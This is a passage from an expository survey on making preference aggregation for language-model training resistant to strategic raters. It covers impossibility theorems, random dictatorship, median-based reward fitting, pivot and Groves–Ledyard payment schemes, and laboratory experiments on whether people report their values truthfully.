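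Under a dictatorship, the dictator's menu contains every option that can win and everyone else's menu contains only one, so each rater gets their favourite option on their menu. The same is true in a majority vote between two options. A rater whose vote cannot change the result has one option on their menu, and a rater with the deciding vote has two and gets the one they vote for. When raters share power over three or more options, the winner would have to be the favourite on many different menus at once, and no rule can guarantee that for every possible set of preferences.

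In 1977 Gibbard extended the theorem to rules that use chance. A strategyproof rule based on rankings must be a lottery over simple rules, each of which either lets one rater's ballot decide the outcome or chooses between two fixed options. Raters still do best by reporting honestly, because the lottery's odds are fixed in advance and an honest ballot is best whichever simple rule is drawn. Both theorems assume that raters neither pay nor receive money based on their reports.

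One such lottery draws two of the three responses at random and lets a random rater choose between them. In the job-offer example it gives A 37% of the time, B 48% and C 15%, in proportion to their Borda scores. If the 55 pretend to prefer C to B, A stays at 37% while C, their last choice, rises to 33%. Raters can therefore gain by lying when the response with the highest Borda score wins, but not when the scores set the odds of a lottery. The drawback is that the model gives C, the rambling answer, 15% of the time even though everyone prefers B.

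Random dictatorship avoids this by drawing one rater at random and picking that rater's favourite, which gives A 55% of the time, B 45% and C never. With three or more options, it is the only strategyproof rule based on rankings that always picks the response everyone ranks first, if there is one. In the job-offer example, it achieves 77% of the best available average if the 45 care more, and 80% if the 55 do.

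### The cost of strategyproof training

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, first show how a rater can gain by misreporting their preferences when a method is not strategyproof. In a version of their example, one rater cares only about accuracy and another only about warmth. One response offers 0.5 points of each, and another offers 0.75 points of accuracy and no warmth. A method that maximises total reward picks the first response, which is worth 0.5 to each rater. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like accuracy, the method picks the second response, which is worth 0.75 to them and nothing to the other rater.

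A rater's lie can harm the group far more than it benefits the rater. In a more extreme constructed example, a rater claims to care intensely about a feature that nobody, including the rater, cares about. Average welfare falls from near its maximum to near zero, and the rater gains almost nothing.

Their main negative result is that a strategyproof method can do just as badly. With $k$ raters, no such method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best achievable average utility, even with unlimited data. The proof turns a training method into a voting rule:

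1. Take any election with $k$ voters. Treat each candidate as a response to one prompt, and give each response a feature of its own, so that a linear reward can assign it any score.
2. Turn each voter into a rater who values their first choice at 1, their second at $1-\delta$ for some tiny $\delta$, and everything else at almost nothing.
3. Run the training method on these raters and declare the response it produces the winner. If the method is strategyproof, so is this voting rule.
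4. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the rule is then a dictatorship or never chooses more than two of the candidates.

A dictatorship does badly if the other $k-1$ raters all rank the dictator's favourite last and share a first choice that the dictator ranks second. The dictator's favourite then has a total utility of about 1, while the others' favourite has almost $k$. A rule confined to two options does even worse when everyone's top two choices are outside that pair.

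For methods that use chance, the difficult case is when every rater has a different favourite but all share a second choice worth almost 1 to each of them. Random dictatorship never picks that second choice and always pleases just one rater, so with 100 raters it achieves about 1% of the best possible average. Adding rules that choose between two fixed options hardly helps, because there can be so many possible compromises that the pair rarely includes the one raters share.

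The proof is less secure for methods that use chance than for deterministic ones. Gibbard's theorem covers rules that remain strategyproof however strongly raters hold their preferences, but the construction checks honesty for only one set of utilities. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that nobody has fully described the strategyproof rules for people who maximise expected utility.

The $1/k$ figure is also a worst case. It arises only when everyone likes a compromise almost as much as their own favourite, and each favourite is worthless to everyone else. Random dictatorship never falls below $1/k$ if no utility is negative, because each rater has a $1/k$ chance of being drawn and then gets at least as much as the best compromise would give them.

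### A median of separately fitted rewards

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem by assuming that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that a policy can set the average amount of each feature independently. Their method fits a separate Bradley-Terry model to each rater's comparisons, takes the median weight on each feature, and optimises the policy for reward under those medians. To allow for estimation error, it maximises the worst-case reward over all sets of weights that are plausible given the data.

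The median limits what a rater can gain by exaggerating. Suppose three raters report weights of −2, 1 and 3 for length. The median is 1, so the policy makes responses longer. If the first rater claims a weight of −100 instead, the average falls from 0.67 to −32, but the median is still 1. Because the policy can adjust each feature separately, only the sign of each median matters. An honest negative weight does as much to make the median negative as an exaggerated one.

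With perfect knowledge of the reported weights, the method would be exactly strategyproof. With $n$ comparisons per rater, $d$ features and $k$ raters, the bounds are, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\text{gain from lying} \lesssim \kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \qquad \text{welfare lost} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^{*} k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

The factors $\kappa$ and $\kappa^{*}$ are large when the comparisons provide little information about some of the features. The size of $\kappa$ depends on how well the comparisons cover all possible policies, because a liar might steer training towards any of them, while $\kappa^{*}$ depends only on how well they cover the best one.

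These bounds require a lot of data from each rater. With 100 raters, ten features and $\kappa^{*}=1$, the last term is still 1 after 100,000 comparisons per rater. Community Alignment, the five-country dataset, has about 65 comparisons per rater.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also claim that the method approaches the best average welfare as raters and comparisons increase. This requires the median weight to approach the average weight, which does not happen in a lopsided population. If 20% of raters give a feature a weight of 1 and 80% give it −0.1, the average is 0.12 and the median is −0.1. However many raters take part, the method then suppresses a feature that would raise average welfare, because the median ignores strong preferences whether they are exaggerated or real.

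The method avoids the $1/k$ result, where choosing one response meant giving up all the others, because it assumes that features can vary independently. That assumption is plausible for tone and formatting, but less so for brevity and thoroughness, since a very short answer can't cover everything.

### Voting on each choice

Wojtowicz and colleagues leave aside the problem of estimating preferences and ask what effects a model can have on each person. They describe the model's use as a series of queries, each a choice between two responses. Let $\alpha_z$ be the difference in features between the two responses in query $z$. A model with weights $\theta$ picks the first one with probability $\sigma(\langle\alpha_z,\theta\rangle)$, and its impact is

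$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\alpha_z\big(\sigma(\langle\alpha_z,\theta\rangle)-\tfrac12\big)\Big].$$

A rater with weights $\theta_i$ then gains $\langle\theta_i,\psi(\theta)\rangle$ relative to what they would get from a model that tosses a coin on every query. Given each person's weights, $\psi(\theta)$ is enough to compute their welfare, and so the average.

The achievable impacts form a convex set, so any average of achievable impacts is also achievable, at least as a limit. This makes it possible to settle each query by a vote. Each rater's report counts only as a vote for one of the two responses to each query, and a vote for a response never makes it less likely to win. Such a rule is strategyproof because each query has only two options and a rater's gains add up across queries. The rule can be a majority vote. Gibbard's theorem does not rule this out because the utilities here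 are linear and so cannot take every possible form.

Random dictatorship is their main example. A developer could implement it by training a separate model for each rater and drawing one at random, but a single model that varies its answers can give everyone the same expected welfare as that draw, exactly or as closely as one likes.

Ordinary RLHF is close to this. If training and use involve the same queries, the fitted model has the same effect as answering each query with a randomly drawn rater's choice. This is strategyproof if raters always choose the response they prefer, and it is random dictatorship if each rater's share of the labels is the same on every query. This is consistent with the Borda example because the model here chooses between two responses in proportion to the votes. Policy training with a light drift penalty instead concentrates on the highest-scoring response overall,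 so there is again a reason to rank C above B.

Noisy labels also weaken the result. Under the noise model used earlier, with $\eta = 5$, a rater who values one response 0.1 above another picks it 62% of the time. A rater who always picks it moves the pooled share about four times as far from one half. This is formally misreporting, although a careful rater would do the same without thinking about strategy.

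Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can lose almost all achievable welfare, even with a fixed number of raters. They measure welfare against a coin toss, so some raters' gains can be negative and the $1/k$ floor doesn't apply. The loss is greatest when a small group strongly prefers one outcome and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite.

They did not find that pattern in four datasets of human choices, on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. The loss was limited in all four, and smaller where majorities were larger. For chatbot responses, they used the Community Alignment dataset, fitted 15 weights to each of 2,387 raters, and calculated the welfare that different rules would give those raters. Even the rule that maximised average welfare left some raters worse off than a coin toss would. The calculation depends on how well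 the weights describe people. The weights predicted about 75% of raters' choices on comparisons held back from the fit. The calculation also assumes that raters label honestly, so it measures how much welfare is lost by using a strategyproof rule, but not how much lying the rule would prevent.

### Do raters have a reason to lie?

The theorems assume that raters care about the trained model and are willing to misreport their preferences to change it. Neither condition is obviously true of paid contractors. A contractor who labels responses for a wage may never use the resulting chatbot, and has more reason to finish quickly or guess what the employer wants. Rushing and guessing can damage the data as much as strategic misreporting does, but a strategyproof rule would not prevent them, because the rater is not trying to influence the model.

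Some raters may have no settled preference to misreport. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* that people often answer without a real opinion or make one up on the spot, and that this is common for the value judgements that matter most in alignment. They conclude that developers should check what the labels measure before deciding how to combine them.

Users who rate replies in a product are different, because they will keep using the model. Activists may want it to favour their side of a dispute, and companies may want it to recommend their products. Where the public can submit ratings, such groups can also recruit enough people to reach a threshold like the 36 in the job-offer example.

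There is little evidence that this happens in chatbot training. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume the motive without documenting it. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa et al., 2025) reports substantial noise in Anthropic's public preference data, and better alignment after removing the labels its method identified as wrong. But a wrong label may be an honest mistake, and the finding is not evidence of coordination.

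Coordinated lying would also be hard to recognise. Asking the same raters again exposes careless ones, who contradict themselves, but a strategic rater can repeat the same lie. If 36 raters falsely rank the rambling answer above the balanced one, the data look exactly as they would if those raters really preferred it. A developer who removed such rankings as implausible would risk discarding honest rankings from people with unusual tastes.

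Developers can still reduce raters' opportunity to gain by lying. They can choose which raters see which comparisons, so that a group cannot concentrate on the pair that matters, and limit how many labels each person contributes. They can also merge near-copies before collecting votes. If C counts as a version of B, only A and B remain, and nobody gains by lying in a vote between two options. In this example, however, A then wins by 55 to 45, so the 55 get the outcome they would have lied to get.

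## Payment schemes for shared goods in theory

The theorems that rule out strategyproof voting assume that no money changes hands. If people can pay, an organiser can charge them for their influence on a decision so that honest reporting is their best strategy. Economists worked out these charges in the 1970s for public goods such as street lighting, and some researchers now propose them for training language models.

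### Is a model's behaviour a public good?

*Decisions of Public Goods Game Through the lens of Game Theory* (Prajapati, 2025) defines a public good by two properties: one person's use of it does not reduce anyone else's, and nobody can be prevented from using it. A single model that serves everyone clearly has the first property. If it gives balanced advice, every user gets balanced advice, and adding a million users does not make the advice less balanced, although it does use more computing power. The second property holds only in part, because a company can lock out people who don't pay. But as long as there is one model, the company can't sell one subscriber firmer advice than another, so subscribers have to settle on a common level of firmness, even if they would have bought different levels on their own.

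The comparison fails where the model adapts to the user, because a personal setting such as whether the chatbot swears is a private good.

The comparison fits poorly for people harmed by a model they don't use, such as the victim of a criminal who got help from a chatbot. The algebra below can include victims by giving the model's behaviour a negative value for them. In practice, though, a developer may never ask victims for their values, and a scheme that charges for influence can charge them for protection from harm.

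### Samuelson's condition and free riding

Let $y$ be the amount of a public good, such as hours of safety testing for a shared chatbot. Let $v_i(y)$ be what that amount is worth to person $i$ in money, and $c(y)$ its cost. If each extra hour is worth less than the one before, total value minus cost is greatest where

$$\sum_i v_i'(y) = c'(y).$$

This is Samuelson's condition, which the economist Paul Samuelson published in 1954. The users' values for one more hour are added together because everyone benefits from the same hour. If an hour costs \$30 and three users value it at \$20, \$12 and \$8, the group should buy it, although none of them would buy it alone. For a yes-or-no decision, the group should go ahead if the total value is more than the cost.

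Voluntary contributions fall short of this level. In Prajapati's example, roommates each have ten hours a week to divide between reading and cleaning. Each has the utility function $x^{1/3}y_i^{2/3}$, where $x$ is the roommates' total cleaning time and $y_i$ is the person's own reading time. Taking the others' cleaning as given, each roommate does best by reading for twice as long as everyone cleans in total, so each of the $n$ roommates cleans for $10/(2n+1)$ hours.

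| Roommates | Voluntary cleaning per person | Voluntary total | Efficient total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 hours | 4 hours | 6.7 hours |
| 3 | 1.4 hours | 4.3 hours | 10 hours |
| 100 | 3 minutes | 5 hours | 333 hours |

Prajapati gives 7.5 hours as the efficient total for three roommates, but that figure doesn't satisfy Samuelson's condition. All the roommates would be better off at the efficient total, but each would then gain by cleaning less, which is called free riding. Volunteers who rate a chatbot's replies are in a similar position, since careful ratings improve the model for everyone but the rater does the work.

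Asking people what the good is worth to them doesn't solve the problem, because they have reason to misreport it. Supporters can exaggerate freely if they pay nothing, but if they pay according to their stated value, as in the economist Erik Lindahl's scheme, they can lower their own price by understating it. *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods* (Groves and Ledyard, 1977) shows that Lindahl's scheme would be efficient if people were honest, but provides too little of the good because they have an incentive not to be.

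### The pivot mechanism

The pivot mechanism separates what a person pays from what that person reports. The organiser picks the decision $d^*$ with the highest total reported value, and each person pays for the loss that their report imposes on the others:

$$p_i = \max_d \sum_{j\neq i} v_j(d) \;-\; \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(d^*).$$

The first term is the most the others could have had if the organiser had ignored person $i$, and the second is what they actually get.

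Suppose Dana, Eli and Faye share a chatbot and are considering a change that would make its advice firmer and cost nothing to make. The change is worth \$30 to Dana and \$20 to Eli, while Faye would pay \$40 to prevent it. The net value is \$10, so the organiser adopts the change.

| Person | Value of the change | Total value to the other two | Payment | Value minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
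| Dana | 30 | −20 | 20 | 10 |
| Eli | 20 | −10 | 10 | 10 |
| Faye | −40 | 50 | 0 | −40 |

Without Dana, the organiser would have rejected the change and saved the other two a combined loss of 20, so Dana pays 20. Without Eli, the others would have avoided a combined loss of 10, so Eli pays 10. Faye pays nothing because the change would have passed without her.

Dana cannot do better by lying. Her report determines whether the change passes, but if it passes, she pays 20 whatever value she reported. She therefore wants it to pass exactly when it is worth more than 20 to her, and reporting honestly produces that result. If it were worth only 15, exaggerating could get it adopted, but she would pay 20 for it. Faye could block the change by claiming a loss of more than 50, but she would then pay 50 to avoid a loss of 40.

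Person $i$ ends up with $v_i(d^*) + \sum_{j\ne i} v_j(d^*)$ minus an amount that $i$'s report cannot affect. If $i$ reports honestly, the organiser maximises this same sum. Honest reporting is therefore a best reply whatever the others report, which makes it a dominant strategy.

But the organiser cannot return the \$30 to the three of them. If it gave each of them \$10 back, Dana could gain by reporting 21 instead of 30. The change would still pass and she would still pay 20, but Eli's charge would rise from 10 to 19, so her third of the money would grow from 10 to 13. Faye could similarly gain by claiming a loss of 49. If both did so, the organiser would reject a change that is worth 10 to the group. The organiser can keep the money or give it to a charity, but the three of them lose it. The change is worth 10 to them and the charges total 30, so together they end up 20 worse off than with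 no change and no charges.

The scheme also removes the incentive to lie only for people acting alone. If Dana and Eli both report 100, the change would still pass if either report were removed, so neither pays anything. Dana's net gain rises from 10 to 30 and Eli's from 10 to 20. This would work even if the change were worth only \$1 to each of them, and Faye would still lose 40. Dana could do the same without Eli by opening two accounts and reporting 100 from each, which is a serious weakness for any scheme run over the internet.

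The mechanism can also treat victims harshly. If Faye's loss were 60, the organiser would reject the change and charge her 50 for blocking it. The charge may be reasonable if she just dislikes firm advice, but not if the change would help someone harm her.

Payments provide a common scale for strength of preference, which comparisons lack. But that scale measures how much money people will give up, which depends on how much they have. Someone poorer than Faye with just as much at stake might be willing to pay only \$15 to stop the change, and the mechanism would count that person's loss as less than half of hers.

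### Efficiency, honesty and a balanced budget

Another set of charges might seem able to keep the money within the group. The economist Theodore Groves described a whole family of schemes in which person $i$ pays

$$p_i = h_i(\text{the others' reports}) - \sum_{j\neq i} v_j(d^*),$$

where $h_i$ can be any function. The pivot mechanism is one member. Green and Laffont (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that no scheme outside this family always makes the efficient decision and makes honesty a dominant strategy. Holmstrom (1979) extended the result to narrower ranges of preferences, including any convex set, so ruling out some unlikely preferences in advance need not open up new schemes.

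It follows that no scheme can combine three properties: efficient decisions, honesty as a dominant strategy, and payments that always add up to zero. With two people who report values $a$ and $b$ for a costless change, the payments add up to zero only if

$$h_1(b) + h_2(a) = \max(a+b,\,0).$$

Suppose each report can be +1 or −1. Adding the equation for two reports of +1 to the equation for two reports of −1 gives 2 on the right-hand side, while adding the equations for the two mixed cases gives 0. But both sums have the same left-hand side, $h_1(1)+h_1(-1)+h_2(1)+h_2(-1)$, so no functions $h_1$ and $h_2$ can satisfy all four equations. Similar numbers lead to a contradiction in a group of any size.

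Apt and Estévez-Fernández (2008), in *Sequential pivotal mechanisms for public project problems*, cite a proof that when a project's cost is divided equally, no strategyproof scheme that never runs a deficit can leave the group better off than the pivot mechanism does in some cases without leaving it worse off in others. In their example, a project costs 300 and three people value it at 110, 80 and 110. The project just breaks even, but the charges leave the group 20 worse off. They show that having people report in turn can reduce this loss. The last person can report 300 instead of 110 at no personal cost, which cancels another person's charge of 10. This depends on goodwill, because the last person gains nothing by it.

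### How Groves and Ledyard balance the budget

Groves and Ledyard keep efficiency and a balanced budget by requiring a Nash equilibrium instead of dominant strategies. Each person's message only has to be a best reply to the messages that the others actually send. Laffont and Maskin (1982), in *Nash and dominant strategy implementation*, call this a considerably weaker requirement.

Each of $n$ people, at least three, sends a number $m_i$, the amount they want to add to what the others have requested. It can be negative. The organiser buys the total, $y=\sum_i m_i$, at a price of $q$ per unit. With equal cost shares, person $i$ pays

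$$\frac{q}{n}\,y \;+\; \frac{\gamma}{2}\left[\frac{n-1}{n}\,(m_i-\bar m_{-i})^2 - s_{-i}^2\right],$$

where $\bar m_{-i}$ and $s_{-i}^2$ are the average and the sample variance of the others' messages, and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. People thus pay extra for departing from the others' average and get a discount when the others disagree among themselves. Summed over everyone, the extras and discounts always cancel, so the payments exactly cover the cost.

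To see why the equilibrium is efficient, consider the message that suits person $i$ best. At that point, the value of one more unit equals what it adds to the person's payment:

$$v_i'(y) = \frac{q}{n} + \gamma\,(m_i - \bar m),$$

where $\bar m$ is the average of all the messages. The differences from the average add up to zero, so summing over everyone gives $\sum_i v_i'(y)=q$, which is Samuelson's condition.

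Suppose Dana, Eli and Faye now have to decide how many hours of testing to buy at \$30 each, with $\gamma = 5$.

| Person | Value of one more hour | Message | Value of 12 hours | Payment | Value minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | $32-y$ | 6 | 312 | 130 | 182 |
| Eli | $22-y$ | 4 | 192 | 100 | 92 |
| Faye | $12-y$ | 2 | 72 | 130 | −58 |

They buy the efficient 12 hours, and their payments cover the cost of \$360. But Dana's message of 6 is best only because the other two ask for 6 hours between them. If they asked for none, her best message would be about 5.1. People therefore have to predict one another's messages or find the equilibrium by trial and error. Groves and Ledyard describe their analysis as static and don't claim that the mechanism is ready for direct use. Three years later, in *The Existence of Efficient and Incentive Compatible Equilibria with Public Goods* (1980),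 they showed that such equilibria exist, so the result isn't vacuous.

Faye would rather have no testing at all than pay \$130 for it. The rules work only if she cannot leave.

### Large groups in which anyone can refuse

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, study decisions that need everyone's agreement when each person's value is private and independent of the others'. They prove that, under mild conditions, the chance that the group approves a worthwhile change approaches zero as the group grows.

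Suppose an improvement to a chatbot costs \$3 per user. Each user values it at \$9 or \$1 with equal probability, and only the user knows which. The average value is \$5, so in a large group the improvement is almost certainly worth buying. Let $P$ be the chance that the group buys it, and let $\delta$ be how much one user raises that chance by reporting \$9 instead of \$1.

1. Users who value it at \$1 agree only if their expected payment is no more than their expected benefit, $P-\delta/2$.
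2. Users who value it at \$9 could claim to value it at \$1, so an honest report can cost them at most $9\delta$ more.
3. As half the users are of each kind, the average expected payment is at most $P+4\delta$.
4. The payments must cover the expected cost of $3P$ per user, so $3P \le P+4\delta$, and hence $P\le 2\delta$.

With $n$ users, no decision rule can make the average $\delta$ larger than about $0.8/\sqrt n$, because a single report rarely changes the outcome. The chance that the group buys the improvement is therefore at most about 16% with 100 users and 1.6% with 10,000. This argument assumes only that honesty is a best reply on average when everyone else is honest, so these limits hold even if honesty is not a dominant strategy.

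Compulsion does avoid this problem. *Mechanism Design by a Politician* (Valvassori Bolgè, 2026) treats free riding as fundamentally a problem of participation and studies majority votes that bind the losing side. The proposer then has to choose whom to leave worse off.

Software companies already use another solution, which is to exclude people who don't pay. In the example, a subscription of \$7 would attract the half of users who value the improvement at \$9. It would raise \$3.50 per user, averaged over all users, which is enough to pay for the improvement. The other half would go without, although serving them would cost almost nothing. A subscription can fund an improvement that everyone likes to some degree, but it doesn't reveal how much subscribers care when they want opposite behaviour. It also can't compensate people outside the service whom the model harms. If their agreement were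 necessary, everyone would have a reason to claim that the model harms them.

### Charging several parties for one fine-tuned model

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) apply the pivot idea to fine-tuning in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*. A company fine-tunes one model for several paying groups, such as the departments of a firm or the hospitals of a city, because separate models would cost too much. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The company then trains the model to maximise the groups' total expected reward, weighted by size, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

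Without payments, honesty is usually not the best strategy. Sun and colleagues require every reward to be at least zero and fix either the highest reward or the sum of all rewards at 1. If a group values some responses more than others and gives none of them a reward of zero, it always gains by understating the reward of the response it likes least. Their remedy is to charge each group

$$p_i = W_{-i}(\text{model trained without } i) - W_{-i}(\text{final model}),$$

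where $W_{-i}$ is the other groups' total weighted reward minus the drift penalty. Honesty about both size and preferences is then a dominant strategy, and no group ever receives money. For the usual drift penalty, Sun and colleagues also prove that any other charges with the same effect on honesty differ from these only by amounts that don't depend on a group's own report.

Suppose two groups of equal size share a model that starts out giving firm and balanced answers equally often. One group gives the firm answer a reward of 1 and the balanced answer 0, and the other does the reverse. With a drift penalty of $\beta=0.5$, the rewards cancel out and training leaves the model unchanged. Each group still pays 0.22, in the same units as its reward, because without that group the model would have given the other group's preferred answer 88% of the time. If the first group claims to be twice its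 real size, the model gives its preferred answer 88% of the time instead of 50%. But its payment rises to 0.76, so its net benefit falls from 0.28 to 0.12.

Sun and colleagues prove that an honest group never ends up with a negative net benefit. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because rewards cannot be negative. In the example, both groups would have been better off keeping the starting model, which was free and worth 0.5 to each. A group that the model harms cannot report the harm, since the lowest reward it can report is zero.

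Here the groups pay the provider, which solves the problem of what to do with the money. But a provider that can choose its customers earns more by bringing together groups that disagree. In the example, the provider collects 0.43 for a model that has not changed, while two groups that wanted the same answer would have paid only 0.07 in total.

Sun and colleagues tested the charges on Llama-2 7B with two simulated groups, one that valued harmlessness and one that valued humour. In a second test, one group valued faithfulness in summaries and the other valued overall quality. Without charges, a group in either test could raise its reward by exaggerating its size or by shifting its reported preferences further from the other group's, but the charges made it better off reporting honestly. The theorem already predicts that result, and the groups were reward models. The tests therefore show that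 exaggeration can benefit a group when there are no charges, but not how real customers would respond to charges.

Computing the charges exactly takes one extra training run per group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can compare only the versions of the model it saved during training, but then honesty is no longer strictly guaranteed. Or it can stop the extra runs early, which preserves honesty but may leave the provider owing money to a group.

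Payments can also go from the planner to the participants. In *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), participants contribute data to a shared model, and the planner has to make net payments to them. Ordinary raters also expect a wage. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes peer-prediction schemes, which pay people for honest judgements when nobody can check the answers directly. Unlike pivot charges, which people pay for their influence, these payments reward raters for information.

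A developer using the pivot mechanism could pay each rater a fixed fee and deduct any pivot charge from it. The fee doesn't depend on the rater's report, so honesty remains a best reply. But among 10,000 raters, one report will rarely change the decision. Raters who guess will almost always receive the same fee and the same model as raters who think carefully, so they have hardly any reason to make an effort.

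## Payment schemes for shared goods in experiments and in use

Honest reporting is everyone's best strategy under the pivot mechanism, but that helps only if people notice it. To check whether they do, an experimenter can tell each laboratory subject what a shared project is worth to them, pay them accordingly, and compare their report with that value. Economists have used this method to test schemes that make honesty a dominant strategy, and they have also tested schemes like Groves and Ledyard's, which rely on a Nash equilibrium. Chen (2008) surveys these experiments in *Incentive-compatible Mechanisms for Pure Public Goods*.

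### How often people report truthfully

The pivot mechanism performed poorly from the start. In *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000) explained the rules to their subjects and asked them to report their values. According to *適合的学習過程の下でのピボタル・メカニズムの真実表明誘発性能* (Soyama and Mori, 2009), a Japanese study of how people learn to report honestly, only about 10% of the reports were truthful. Attiyeh and colleagues could not explain the misreports, which cost far more than they had expected, and concluded that the mechanism did not deserve further practical consideration.

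In Kawagoe and Mori's 2001 experiment, the share was 17% when subjects knew only the rules. Saijo and Yamato (2007) report in *セキュア遂行*, a Japanese article on theory and experiments, that it rose to nearly half when subjects were also given a table of what each combination of reports would pay.

| Experiment | What subjects faced | Truthful reports |
|---|---|---|
| Attiyeh and colleagues | Yes-or-no project, rules only | About 10% |
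| Kawagoe and Mori | Yes-or-no project, rules only | 17% |
| Kawagoe and Mori | Yes-or-no project, rules and payoff table | Nearly half |
| Soyama and Mori | Yes-or-no project, three possible reports, computer opponent | 53.5% |
| Soyama and Mori | Project of variable size, three possible reports, computer opponent | 65.7% |
| Cason and colleagues | Yes-or-no project, payoff table only | 50% of pairs |
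| Cason and colleagues | Project of variable size, payoff table only | 81% of pairs |

The last two rows count a pair only if both members played their best strategy. If the members chose independently, the rates for individuals were about 70% and 90%. Someone choosing at random among the three possible reports would be truthful a third of the time, which makes the 53.5% less impressive than it looks.

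### Misunderstanding the rules

The jump from 17% to nearly half suggests that many people cannot work out from the rules alone that truthful reporting is their best strategy. In an earlier experiment, Mori and Soyama reduced the problem to two players and three possible reports, and still only 64% of reports were truthful. Quite a few subjects calculated their earnings as if the pivot charge did not exist. Exaggerating or understating would often be sensible without the charge, so these subjects chose well given their mistaken calculations.

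In Vickrey auctions for several units, where honest bidding is also a dominant strategy, Masuda and colleagues (2022) found that advising bidders to bid their true value raised the share of such bids from 20% to 47%, still less than half. It is unclear whether the bidders understood the auction or just followed the advice. The difference matters if the organiser's advice might be self-serving, because bidders who don't understand the auction might follow bad advice just as readily.

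### When a misreport costs nothing

Kawagoe and Mori offered another explanation. Under the pivot mechanism, no report does better than the truth, but in any round some other report does just as well, so people who learn from their earnings get little guidance. Soyama and Mori tested this idea in an experiment. In one version, a subject and a computer decided whether to carry out a project that cost 122 and was worth 70 to the subject. Each could report a value of 50, 70 or 90, and they shared the cost equally. The table gives the subject's payoff after any pivot charge.

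| Subject's report | Computer reports 50 | Computer reports 70 | Computer reports 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | −9 | 9 |
| 70 (truthful) | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 90 | −2 | 9 | 9 |

Over 18 rounds, the computer made each report six times in random order. A subject who always exaggerated would lose 2 points in each of six rounds and finish with 96 points, compared with 108 for an honest subject.

In the comparison treatment, subjects and the computer chose the size of a project, and each additional unit was worth less than the one before. Any misreport cost the subject the same amount in every round, whatever the computer did. Someone who always misreported would earn 75% less than an honest subject, compared with 11% less for the exaggerator in the yes-or-no version.

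Twenty students played the yes-or-no version twice, and 33 others played the variable one. In the first nine rounds, 49% of reports were truthful in the yes-or-no version and 46% in the variable one. In the last nine, the shares were 58% and 86%. By the sixteenth round, 82% of subjects in the variable version had permanently settled on truthful reporting, compared with 25% in the yes-or-no version. The students had evidently not deduced the best strategy from the instructions, and learned it when they could see its effect on their earnings.

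Soyama and Mori also simulated players that followed simple learning rules. One rule favoured whichever report had most often earned the highest payoff so far and least often the lowest. Over 10,000 simulations, players using this rule reported truthfully 57% of the time in the yes-or-no version and 86% in the variable one, so the difference can arise without players understanding the mechanism.

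The comparison does not separate two possible causes, because the variable version made honesty the only best reply and also made misreporting much more expensive. Perhaps a yes-or-no project with higher stakes would have worked nearly as well. A related experiment by Kawagoe and Mori also suggests that making honesty the only best reply may not be enough. With five people, ten possible reports and ten rounds, only 20% reported truthfully. Ten rounds were probably too few to learn from such a large payoff table.

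### Bad equilibria

Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) suspect a further cause. Many strategyproof schemes have Nash equilibria besides the honest one, and some of these produce the wrong decision. Suppose a project is worth 8 to one person and −6 to another, so it should go ahead. If the first person reports 1 and the second reports −20, the project is rejected, and neither can gain by changing only their own report. The first would have to pay 20 for a project worth 8 to them, and the second already has the decision they prefer.

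Cason, Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato tested this explanation in *Secure Implementation Experiments* (2006), with 80 subjects in Tokyo and at Purdue University in the United States. Half of them faced the yes-or-no project just described. They saw only a payoff table with 25 choices for each player, so nobody had to understand the rules. Of the 625 combinations, 162 were equilibria in which the project went ahead and 165 were equilibria in which it did not. Subjects had a different partner in every round, for eight rounds in Tokyo and ten at Purdue.

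The other 40 subjects chose the level of a public good. Each stated an ideal level, the outcome was the average of the two, and each paid a charge equal to the squared distance between the outcome and the partner's stated ideal. With a true ideal of 12 and reports $r_1$ and $r_2$, the first person's payoff is

$$-\left(\frac{r_1+r_2}{2}-12\right)^2-\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{2}\right)^2 = -\frac{(r_1-12)^2+(r_2-12)^2}{2}.$$

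A report that is off by 2 costs 2, and one that is off by 4 costs 8, whatever the partner says. Honesty is also the only equilibrium. (The experiment used whole numbers and rounded payoffs, so small misreports could sometimes be free.)

Both members of a pair played their best strategy in 146 of 180 cases in this treatment, and in 90 of 180 with the yes-or-no project. That difference fits the theory, but the outcomes of the other 90 pairs with the yes-or-no project do not support bad equilibria as the cause. Of those pairs, 60 were in an equilibrium with the right decision and one was in a bad equilibrium. The remaining 29 were in no equilibrium, and none of them carried out the project. Saijo and Yamato acknowledge that, on these data, the pivot mechanism led people to good equilibria.

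The project went ahead in 150 of 180 cases, or 83%, even though only half the pairs made the choices that are optimal in theory. Misreports that don't affect a person's own earnings explain this result better than bad equilibria do, because they usually don't affect the decision either. It is less clear whether the subjects gained. The project was worth a total of 2 to each pair, but an honest pair paid a charge of 6, so together they would have been better off without the project. Laboratory groups have even kept more of the possible gains under voluntary contributions than under the pivot mechanism.

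### Learning that does not settle down

With the Groves–Ledyard mechanism, people have to find the equilibrium by adjusting to one another's messages, and they can overshoot when everyone corrects the same error at once. Suppose three people have together asked for one hour of testing too many. If each cuts one hour, the total will be two hours too low. If each then adds two hours, it will be four hours too high.

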